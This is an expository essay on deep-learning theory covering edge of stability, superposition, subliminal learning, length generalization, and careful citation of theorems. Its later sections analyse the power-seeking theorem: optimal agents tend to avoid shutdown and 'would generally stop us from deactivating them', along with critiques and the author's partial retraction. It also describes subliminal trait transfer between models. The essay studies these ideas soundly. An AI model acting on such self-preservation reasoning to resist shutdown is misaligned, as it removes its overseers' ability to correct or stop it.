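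So the toy gave the right number and the wrong consequence. The reason is that a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so once the weight starts to diverge, nothing can stop it. In a network, moving the weights also changes the curvature. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, repaired the toy by adding the next term of the loss, the cubic one. Let $x$ now be the displacement in the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

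$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,x_t^2\right).$$

Ordinary training pushes the sharpness up at a rate set by $\alpha$. Once $y$ is positive, the swings in $x$ grow. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. It keeps falling until $y$ is negative and the swings have died down, and then the cycle starts again. The swings reduce the sharpness that makes them grow, as predators reduce the prey they live on.

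This derivation assumes that there is only one unstable direction and that training tends to raise the sharpness, a tendency nobody has yet explained. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) dropped the restriction to one direction by predicting the average path of the weights instead of every swing. Their equations closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. Their derivation is informal and, like the earlier one, is for training that uses all the data at every step.

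Developers train language models on small random batches, usually with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the formula $2/\eta$ with a simulation. They took a checkpoint, approximated the loss around it with a quadratic, and looked for the smallest step size at which training on the quadratic would diverge. They did this for more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters.

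At many checkpoints the critical step size was close to the one in use, so the edge of stability is common in language models too, though not universal. Below a certain batch size, the simulations after the early phase of training stayed bounded at every step size tried, and a large enough cut in the learning rate moved training away from the edge for the rest of the run. Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved slightly downwards in some direction. A quadratic with such a direction diverges at any step size, so they had to cancel this curvature before they could look for the critical step size.

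The optimizer also matters. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the newer optimizer Muon in models of up to a billion parameters. A generalized sharpness still levelled off, but other parts of the original picture no longer accompanied this levelling off and had to be measured separately. In a small transformer, Farid found several curvatures 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$ without any divergence, so stopping every run whose sharpness passed that threshold would discard healthy ones.

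### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the puzzle of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. A feature here is an input that may be absent (zero) or present. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

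A short calculation shows why a pentagon can work. If the five directions have length 1.2 and only one feature is present, with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives about 1.45, along the two neighbouring directions about 0.45, and along the other two a negative number. The network's output step subtracts 0.45 and replaces negative numbers with zero, so the final readings are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If two neighbouring features are present at once, each has a final reading of about 1.45 instead of 1. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions.

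They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The neurons that prompted the work respond to several things, but this doesn't prove superposition, because a network can have such neurons without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating features stored at exact right angles also produces them. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a trained model.

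Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, got a number out of the toy. (The second Liu is Ziming Liu, who classified toy models by their networks and data.) It has long been known that language models improve steadily with size. Suppose the loss falls with the width $w$ of the network, the length of its hidden vectors, as

$$L = \frac{C}{w^{k}} + L_0 ,$$

where $L_0$ is what no amount of width can remove. In the toy, $k$ depends on whether the network uses superposition and on how unequal the feature frequencies are. Let the $i$th most common feature have a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. Without superposition, the loss comes from the rare features that the network drops, and $k$ is about $\alpha - 1$ when $\alpha$ is above 1. With strong superposition, the network drops nothing, and the loss comes from overlaps between features. The average squared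 overlap of many directions packed into $w$ dimensions is about $1/w$, so $k$ is about 1. For steep frequencies, $k$ rises to $2(\alpha-1)$, a rule that Liu and colleagues observed in experiments and didn't derive fully.

In natural language $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the toy would have $k$ near 0 without superposition and near 1 with it. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the fitted $k$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are much closer to 1 than to 0, though the first is below 1 by more than twice its stated error. In practice the gap is small, because doubling the width removes 47% of the reducible loss at $k = 0.91$ and 50% at $k = 1$.

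This is good evidence against the version of the toy without superposition, but weaker evidence for superposition, because other accounts also give $k = 1$. In one of these, parts of a wide network do the same job independently and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues reply that this account applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. The larger models in each family are also deeper, so width isn't the only thing that varies.

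A second check in the paper rules out even less. The vectors the models use to score tokens had average squared overlaps of roughly $1/w$, as expected. But random directions in $w$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/w$, so a model with random vectors would pass too.

The formulas suggest a better test, which is to train small language models of different widths on artificial text with steeper word frequencies:

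| Frequency exponent $\alpha$ | Strong superposition | No superposition | Averaging of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 1$ |
| 2 | $k = 2$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1$ |

At $\alpha = 2$ only strong superposition gives $k = 2$.

Shi and colleagues recount a dispute in which a good score was misleading. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. It beat a baseline that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. When they set the mixing to zero, the advantage disappeared, so the original score wasn't evidence for that conclusion. A later study removed the mixing and penalized large errors more heavily, and this time the network did learn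 to share its neurons among all 100 functions.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a surprising effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A prompt tells a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, and the model then writes only sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats, although the numbers never mention them.

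Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this might happen. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. A stripped-down version needs only two quantities. Let the vector $a$ be the direction in weight space that most increases some feature of the number-writing, and $b$ the direction that most increases the liking for cats. The teacher takes a small step $\epsilon b$ towards cats. This changes its number-writing by $\epsilon\,(a\cdot b)$. The student copies that change by moving its own weights along $a$ in proportion, and its liking for cats changes by

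$$\epsilon\,(a\cdot b)(a\cdot b) = \epsilon\,(a\cdot b)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so the student either moves towards cats or stays where it is, whatever the numbers look like. A student with different starting weights has its own directions $a'$ and $b'$, and the result becomes $\epsilon\,(a\cdot b)(a'\cdot b')$, which may be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a fuller version for networks with many outputs, again assuming identical starting weights.

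The theorem doesn't cover students whose base model differs from the teacher's, but the mechanism in its proof suggests that the effect should weaken or vanish for them. If the numbers instead carried a hidden meaning that any competent model could read, changing the student's base model would matter much less. Testing a student with a different base model can therefore help distinguish between these two explanations.

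*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) ran it in both directions between the models OLMo and Qwen. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait, with the untrained student's percentage in parentheses.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teaches Qwen | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen teaches OLMo | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

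Four of the six percentages fell, and the largest rise was 1.3 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) repeated the test with a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model got better at it after training on the answers. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. The same Nemotron model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but didn't learn it from the answers.

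*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each response also destroys the effect. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so this result counts against the simplest version of another explanation, in which a liking for owls (say) makes certain number tokens more frequent and the student learns from their frequency.

The boundary is less sharp than these results suggest. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training data and their order, and the model's size and architecture, and found that subliminal learning requires none of them to match. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, with decent evidence of transfer between different ones. The theorem gives a sufficient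 condition, so these findings don't contradict it, but they do refute the reading that it proves a developer can safely train on the output of another company's model. One possible explanation for the transfer is that models trained on similar data develop similar internal structures, so that $a'\cdot b'$ tends to have the same sign as $a\cdot b$ even without shared weights.

The bridge premise also has a gap that the positive results can hide. The theorem is about a teacher whose weights change, but in the cat experiment only the teacher's prompt changes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the prompt acts like a vector added to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns to produce the same vector by itself. If so, a trait should transfer only if adding the vector directly can induce it, and the results for Qwen and OLMo fit that prediction.

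Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training small add-on matrices. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to LoRA, whereas *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect doesn't need it. Both could be partly right if LoRA affects the strength of the transfer but isn't necessary for it.

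### Length generalization

A network trained to add five-digit numbers may or may not be able to add ten-digit ones. Formal language theory has produced surprisingly good predictions of which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

The toy here is a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out easily. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to perform a task on longer inputs than they were trained on if a short program in one such language, RASP-L, solves the task at every length. In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues made the idea more exact with a related language, C-RASP, whose programs can count how many earlier positions meet a condition, then add and compare the counts. They considered an idealized learner that selects for simplicity among the transformers that fit the data. They proved that if a program in a version of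 C-RASP solves a task, this learner will generalize to longer inputs on that task, provided the training inputs are long enough.

A C-RASP program can easily decide whether a string of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing, but no C-RASP program can decide whether the number of ones is odd (the parity problem). Parity is also hard for the network itself. An attention head that averages over $n$ symbols measures the share of ones, and changing one symbol moves that share by only $1/n$ but reverses the parity. The later layers have to react to a difference of 2 percentage points at 50 symbols and 0.1 percentage points at 1,000. Weights that are just sensitive enough for the training lengths will therefore fail on longer strings.

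Copying makes a better test, because two versions of the task look almost the same to a person. If no symbol repeats, a transformer can copy a string by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original string and writing the one that comes next. This rule fails on the string A B A C, because A is followed by B in one place and C in another. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer can copy strings longer than those it was trained on if they have no repeats, but will fail if they do. Someone who expected transformers to fail at anything longer than their training data would predict failure in both cases, and someone who judged by how hard the task is for people would predict no difference.

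Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on majority, sorting and copying without repeats, but not on parity, addition or copying with repeats.

Zhou and colleagues also used the theory to change the outcome. Ordinary addition has no short RASP-L program, partly because the transformer has to line up matching digits and carry from right to left. They wrote the digits in reverse order and added markers to show which ones belong together. Addition in this format has a short program, and the transformers became much better at adding longer numbers. This intervention is stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the arithmetic stays the same and only the length of the shortest program changes.

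All of this concerns small transformers that learn one task from scratch. The proof also applies only to inputs that are "long enough", without specifying a length. A chatbot that can write out intermediate steps or run code has options the small transformers lacked, so the theory doesn't imply that chatbots can't solve the parity problem.

### Changing one feature at a time

When a toy model and a real system behave differently, there are usually dozens of possible causes. Liu narrows them down by changing one feature at a time, a method Liu calls interpolation. If the toy shows an effect that the real system lacks, the effect must weaken or vanish at some step between them, and the feature changed at that step matters.

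Liu suggested a test for the image generator whose odd behaviour a student had reproduced in a toy: keep the full network, but replace the photographs with ten pictures, one for each category in the collection. If the behaviour survives, the variety of the photographs isn't essential. If it disappears, one can add pictures back until it returns. In another project, a student couldn't make simple data complicated enough to reproduce an effect, but the team found a setting that could simplify the real data, so they could start from there instead.

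Different groups extended the work on the edge of stability in steps, from a quadratic to a small network, then to momentum, then to random batches and AdamW, and finally to language models. Random batches mattered because they made the effect depend on the batch size. The study of subliminal learning took a similar approach, varying starting weights, data, size and architecture separately.

Interpolation works less well when features interact. If a toy and a real system differ in five features, there are 32 possible combinations, and changing one feature at a time tests only six of them. If the effect disappears at the fourth step, the cause may be the fourth feature alone or its combination with one of the three before it. Changing the features in a different order is an easy way to check. Some steps also can't be taken gradually. For example, nobody can test a commercial chatbot with half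 its post-training removed unless the company cooperates.

### How much has theory achieved?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. They point to exactly solvable toy networks, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour shared by many different networks. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and they want its limits stated explicitly. They expect it to describe averages and totals, such as the loss or the sharpness, much as the theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule.

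The strongest practical example concerns the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. Theory shows how to rescale them as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. The same line of work also shows that a convenient scaling can mislead. As the width goes to infinity, training hardly changes the network's internal representations if the last layer's weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but it does change them if the weights shrink in proportion to one over the width. Early theorems used the first scaling, which is easier to analyse, and they often overestimated how much data real networks need.

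Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in the everyday practice of deep learning. Online critics of the paper were harsher. One complained that the field has mostly explained things experimenters already knew, and that engineers could have found the rescaling rules by trial and error or with a very simple toy. The same critic thought the superposition toy had been more productive than most of the sophisticated mathematics, because it led to tools for inspecting networks that at least one leading company uses. This is a fair argument that the toy is useful, but weaker evidence that it is right. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which versions of such tools that had barely changed from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

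One respondent drew a different lesson from the poor connection between theory and the largest models, that the structure of the data is probably what matters and theorists have mostly neglected it. Another compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when each theory explained only a small part of what physicists saw but giving up would have been a mistake. Within days, the critic had read more of the work on wide networks that learn new representations and had become slightly more positive.

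The critic's favourite example is a test that a theory failed. For years, theorists had tried to explain why networks do well on new data by proving that the functions they can learn are simple in some sense. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a large collection of photographs with random ones and trained a standard network on them. It learned the random labels of 95% of its training pictures, but could only guess on new ones because there was no pattern to find. The same kind of network, trained in nearly the same way on real labels, does well on new pictures. Any explanation that refers only to the network and the training method, and not to the data, would have to predict that both networks do well on new pictures, which is false for the one trained on random labels.

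Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, raise a problem that comes before any test of an explanation, which is whether the thing to be explained happens outside the laboratory. They discuss three famous puzzles:

- double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows;
- grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, learns the general rule;
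- the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network contains a small one that would have learned just as well by itself.

They argue that there is little evidence that many prominent examples of such phenomena occur in real applications, and that explaining each one separately may be an inefficient way to make progress. They don't want researchers to abandon the puzzles, which they consider useful for refining broader theories. A theory of grokking might predict, to within a few training steps, when a small network will suddenly learn to add. A correct prediction would be strong evidence for the theory over its rivals, but it would give a chatbot's developer no reason to expect sudden leaps unless somebody had also found grokking in chatbots.

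The optimists have the stronger case that theory can make predictions, because the thresholds for momentum and the contrast between the two copying tasks are too specific to dismiss as explanations after the fact. But the critics are right that most of the successes concern coarse quantities or small networks, and that learning mechanics isn't meant to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned. For example, knowing that a chatbot trained at the edge of stability doesn't help an auditor determine whether it will leak a customer's password.

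## How to state what a cited result supports

Even a theorem that passes a discriminating test can be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Writers have to shorten a result to cite it, and they often drop the conditions first. The next writer may then copy the short version without reading the paper. This happened to a theorem about power-seeking, although the mathematics was right and the paper's authors stated the limits.

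### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that superintelligent AI systems might seek a great deal of power whatever their goals, because power helps with nearly any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

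They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big] .$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward that an agent starting at $s$ can expect, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a workshop, where it must choose one of two jobs and do it forever. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The workshop has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, so walking into it counts as seeking power.

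The theorem also gives "most" an exact meaning. Let the robot care only about its average reward in the long run, so that only the final state matters, and distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among "off", A and B. There are six ways to do this. Switching off is optimal in the two where "off" gets the 3, and the workshop is optimal in the other four. More generally, take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. Let $N_{\text{on}}$ be the number of rearrangements under which only staying on is optimal, and $N_{\text{off}}$ the number under which only switching off is. If "off" is a single final state and the robot could settle somewhere else instead, then

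$$N_{\text{on}} \geq N_{\text{off}} .$$

With 1,000 jobs instead of two, and no ties, switching off would be optimal in only one rearrangement out of 1,001.

This count of reward functions doesn't give the probability that a developer will choose any one of them. A developer who wants the robot to switch off will give "off" the highest reward. If developers manage this nine times out of ten, optimal robots will switch off just as often, even though most rearrangements favor the workshop. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

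"Power" also has a milder meaning here than in ordinary speech. In one example from Turner and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it, and optimal policies tend not to break the vase right away because that would reduce the robot's options. They write that they don't yet formally understand when optimal policies disempower anyone else. Seeking power isn't always optimal, either. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only one third, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

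Turner and colleagues state that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. But in the same closing pages they also write, much more memorably, that agents with optimal average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

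### How the claim grew and its author withdrew

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the organization LawZero, cites the theorem along with several other works. It presents self-preservation and power-seeking as "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization", which a sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire whatever its final goal. The theorem is about optimal policies, whereas this claim is about "a sufficiently capable system". "Near-universal" is also much stronger than $N_{\text{on}} \geq N_{\text{off}}$, and would require many alternatives to being off and a reason to weight all rearrangements equally. The sentence opens with "Theoretical arguments suggest", but this hedge doesn't identify which condition to check. The paper also says that language models may acquire these tendencies by learning to imitate human drives, which doesn't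 depend on the theorem.

In May 2023 Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that explains the theorem. Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". This quote refers to the post, which describes an early version of the paper with an extra assumption about how rewards are distributed. But Turner's objection, that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, also applies to the paper.

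Turner explained the objection in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). In modern training, the reward mainly controls how strongly each update reinforces what the network just did, so a network can earn reward without aiming at it. For example, a robot that always found its charger under a blue lamp may have learned to look for blue lamps. Turner regrets that confusing earning reward with aiming at it led him to have "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems."

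The essay also argues against predicting what training will produce by counting possibilities, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. For example, suppose a network must answer yes or no to 100 inputs and trains on 50 of them. Only about one in 475 million of the sets of answers that fit the training data gets at least 45 of the other 50 right. Based on counting alone, we would expect networks to almost never do well on new inputs, yet they often do. A footnote lists Turner's own two papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments".

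Turner's retraction is also limited in scope. In the essay, he explicitly excludes training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous, which many developers now do. Citing the essay to show that today's agents won't seek power would repeat the original mistake of claiming more than the source supports, this time in the opposite direction.

### Later theorems about trained agents

The second of those papers, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the result holds even for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing the rewards can redirect their choices. Suppose the robot picks each final state with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. Then it switches off with a probability of 67%, 24% or 9%, depending on whether "off" has a reward of 3, 2 or 1. This robot often makes mistakes, but it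 is still more likely to stay on than to switch off in four of the six arrangements.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is a good example of how to state the bridge premise. It predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner later doubted this condition, and a reader of the thesis can see at once that the doubt affects the prediction.

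*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes a training algorithm that produces an optimal policy on the training data, so the "trained agents" in its title are idealized. To apply its theorem to a commercial model, a writer needs evidence that real training comes close enough to this ideal.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines what these theorems contribute to the long argument that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That argument requires agents that pursue power, not just ones that would find it useful, and that gain enough of it to disempower people. A robot that avoids breaking a vase to keep its options open satisfies the theorem but gains nowhere near that much power.

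### How often citations fail

Medicine has the best evidence on how citations go wrong. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce a protein called beta amyloid that then injures them. He mapped the citations among all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief.

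Greenberg looked for three kinds of distortion. Bias means citing the papers that support a belief and neglecting those that count against it. Amplification means citing papers that repeat the belief but contain no data on it. Invention includes citing a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg concluded that these distortions can start information cascades that give a claim unfounded authority. The study covers only one belief, so it can't show how common these distortions are. But it does show why ten papers that all cite the power-seeking theorem aren't ten pieces of evidence.

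Ten days after the study appeared, a summary in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, accidentally provided an example by describing the belief as one about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients. Beta amyloid builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, but the papers Greenberg studied were about a different illness.

For the frequency of such errors, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared claims with the sources cited for them. The studies covered about 32,000 claims:

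| Kind of error | Share of claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% |
| Major error | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% |

In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. One paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source reports 42 abscesses in 40 patients. At these rates, an article with 50 cited claims would contain about eight errors, four of them major.

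The studies vary widely, and a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The true average may also be higher, because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many claims the researchers had checked in 22 of the studies, and the error rate in those was 12.7%, against 21.5% in the rest. They found no improvement over the decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had reported a total of 25.4%, but the same 28 studies give 17.0% under the newer way of counting, so the apparent drop comes from the change in method.

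These figures don't directly apply to machine-learning theory. A theorem is easier to quote exactly than a clinical finding, but it takes more mathematics to check whether a theorem supports a claim about a chatbot than to check a patient count.

### Existing norms

Several fields already ask authors to state how far their results generalize. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". In it, authors say which people, materials and procedures they expect the result to hold for, and why. This makes replication fairer, because only a failure within the declared range counts against the claim. The same idea would work for toy models. An author could predict that a formula holds for base models of any size but not after post-training, and readers would know which test could refute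 it.

In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized "mathiness" in machine learning, which is mathematics that impresses readers without informing them. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW descends. The paper included a theorem about convex losses, which have no bad local minima, but Adam was mainly used to train neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Adam still trained networks well, so the theorem was never the reason to use it.

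NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state on a checklist whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and whether every theoretical result comes with all its assumptions and a complete proof. An author can truthfully answer yes to the second question even if no trained network satisfies any of the assumptions. Neither question requires later writers to check a theorem's assumptions before citing it.

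*Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors cite individual claims instead of whole papers, so that readers can trace each claim back to the data and methods behind it. It treats a citation as a summary of its backing, in Toulmin's sense, and holds that a claim is in doubt if the summary distorts that backing.

Norms like these have shown little sign of making citations more accurate. Baethge and Jergas had hoped for an improvement because misquotation had received so much attention in publishing, but they found none. Turner and colleagues stated their constraints on generality clearly, but did so near the end of the paper, and other writers still claimed more than the result supports.

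### Farid's evidence labels

Farid's review has a more visible safeguard: it labels the evidence for claims in a table. The table matches 15 concepts from dynamical systems theory, such as fixed points and chaos, with what happens in a language model over its layers, training steps and generated tokens. Nearly every entry has a letter for its evidence: P if someone has proved the correspondence for a model of the system, M if someone has measured it in trained networks, and C if it is a conjecture. Of the 45 cells, 11 contain only a question mark because Farid found no study.

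A reader can therefore see at a glance that a text's escape from a repetition loop has been both proved and measured, while "long coherent stretches before drift" is a conjecture. Few reviews make this distinction so openly. Making it takes almost no space, which partly answers the complaint that precision makes writing unreadable.

A single letter can't record everything a citation should state. The table's entry for tokens collapsing into a cluster has a P, which is correct for the idealized transformer. But the table has no letter for "tested and not found", so someone who read only the table wouldn't learn that Farid tested a trained GPT-2 and found no such clustering.

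The letter M, for "measured", can also mislead readers. In the row for Lyapunov exponents, the entry for generated text is "divergence of nearby generations", marked M. Researchers did see the texts diverge, but a reader who combined the row's heading with the M would wrongly conclude that somebody had measured the exponent. M also doesn't show whether the network was GPT-2 or a current chatbot. Two short entries would fix most of this. One would name the system in the proof, and the other would give the network tested and the result.

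### A procedure for citing a theorem

A writer can avoid most of these mistakes by going through six steps. The power-seeking theorem serves as the example.

1. Name the object the theorem is about. Here it is an optimal policy in a finite Markov decision process, not "AI".
2. Keep the quantifiers. "For most rearrangements of the rewards" must not turn into "for nearly every goal a developer would choose".
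3. State the assumptions that the conclusion depends on. Optimality matters less than it seemed, since agents that choose imperfectly show the same tendency. The equal weighting of rearrangements matters a great deal.
4. Say whether the bridge premise is measured, argued or assumed. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to generalize to learned policies, but they hadn't measured this.
5. Cite the test separately from the theorem, with the system on which somebody ran it. If there is no test, say so.
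6. Choose a verb that matches. "Proved" belongs to the theorem's own object and "found" to a measurement. If the bridge premise is only argued, "gives a reason to expect" is about right. If the writer has simply assumed it, the theorem "raises the possibility".

The statement might read: "If an agent maximizes its average reward and has many alternatives to being off, it will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its rewards. Nobody has shown that training produces such agents." Keeping the two claims separate helps a reader who disagrees identify which one to dispute.

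### Three sentences rewritten

Take a claim about attractors: "Mathematicians have proved that transformers collapse all their tokens to a single point, so chatbots inevitably blur long prompts together." The theorem concerns an idealized transformer, and "inevitably" treats a limit at infinite depth as something that happens within a few dozen layers. There is also a relevant test, which the sentence leaves out. A better version is:

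Mathematicians have proved that tokens almost always converge to a single point in an idealized transformer with unlimited depth and the simplest possible weights. Farid found no steady increase in the tokens' alignment in a trained GPT-2 with 12 layers.

The claim about chatbots is gone because none of the evidence was about how chatbots handle long prompts. To keep it, a writer would have to test whether a chatbot confuses details more often as its prompts get longer.

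The second sentence is about controllability: "Control theory proves that a ten-token prompt can make a language model say anything." The theorem behind it is about one attention head, and it identifies outputs that prompts cannot produce. Simply counting the possible prompts also refutes the claim for any model that always picks its most likely token. The impressive evidence came from a computer search by Bhargava and colleagues:

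Bhargava and colleagues used prompts of at most ten tokens to get Falcon-7b to produce the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage in 97% of cases. When the target was a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, they succeeded in 46% of cases.

The rewritten sentence omits the theorem because citing control theory would make the claim sound more authoritative without supporting it. It keeps the quantifier by stating only that the researchers found suitable prompts, not that ordinary users would type them.

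The third sentence cites a Lean proof: "A machine-checked proof shows that training can't get stuck in a bad solution." Furman and colleagues proved something narrower about tree tensor networks, and their result concerns the average error over all possible inputs, not over a finite training set. Here is a version that stays within it:

Furman and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that if a tree tensor network can represent its target exactly, it has no bad local minimum among weights that are as small as possible for the function they compute. Training such a network can still stall at saddle points, and whether the result extends to language models is an open question.

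A saddle point is a place where the error is flat but some direction eventually leads down. For the parity problem with $n$ bits, Furman and colleagues prove that the network has saddles so flat that a downward direction first appears in terms of order $n/2$ or higher in the error's Taylor expansion. The original sentence is therefore wrong even about the toy model.

It also matters which statements a writer calls "machine-checked". The Lean proofs don't cover the suggestion that hard targets may produce flat saddles more generally, which Furman and colleagues call a conjecture. Calling the whole paper machine-checked would make that conjecture sound more certain than they claim.

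### Does this make writing timid?

Readers may skip sentences with so many conditions, and a warning full of qualifications may not persuade anyone to act. A headline has no room for six items, and repeating every assumption at every mention would make an article tedious. A writer can give the conditions once, next to the first claim, and use a shorter version afterwards, as long as it doesn't claim more than the full one. For example, "short prompts can strongly steer a model's next word" is about as short as "short prompts can make a model say anything", and it is true of the models that Bhargava and colleagues tested.

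Vague hedges make writing timid more often than exact conditions do. "Power-seeking may be near-universal" is hedged but still overreaches, because it leaves out what the claim depends on. A writer who names the conditions can state the rest as firmly as the proof allows, with no hedge, as in "An optimal agent with many alternatives avoids shutdown under most rearrangements of its rewards."

The worry about warnings is more serious, because people sometimes have to act before anyone can test a bridge premise. A writer can say that the possibility is serious, that nobody has ruled it out, and that waiting for proof would be dangerous, all without overstating the theorem. If a warning relies on an overstated theorem and the theorem's own author calls the result irrelevant, readers may dismiss the warning too, even if there were other good reasons for it.
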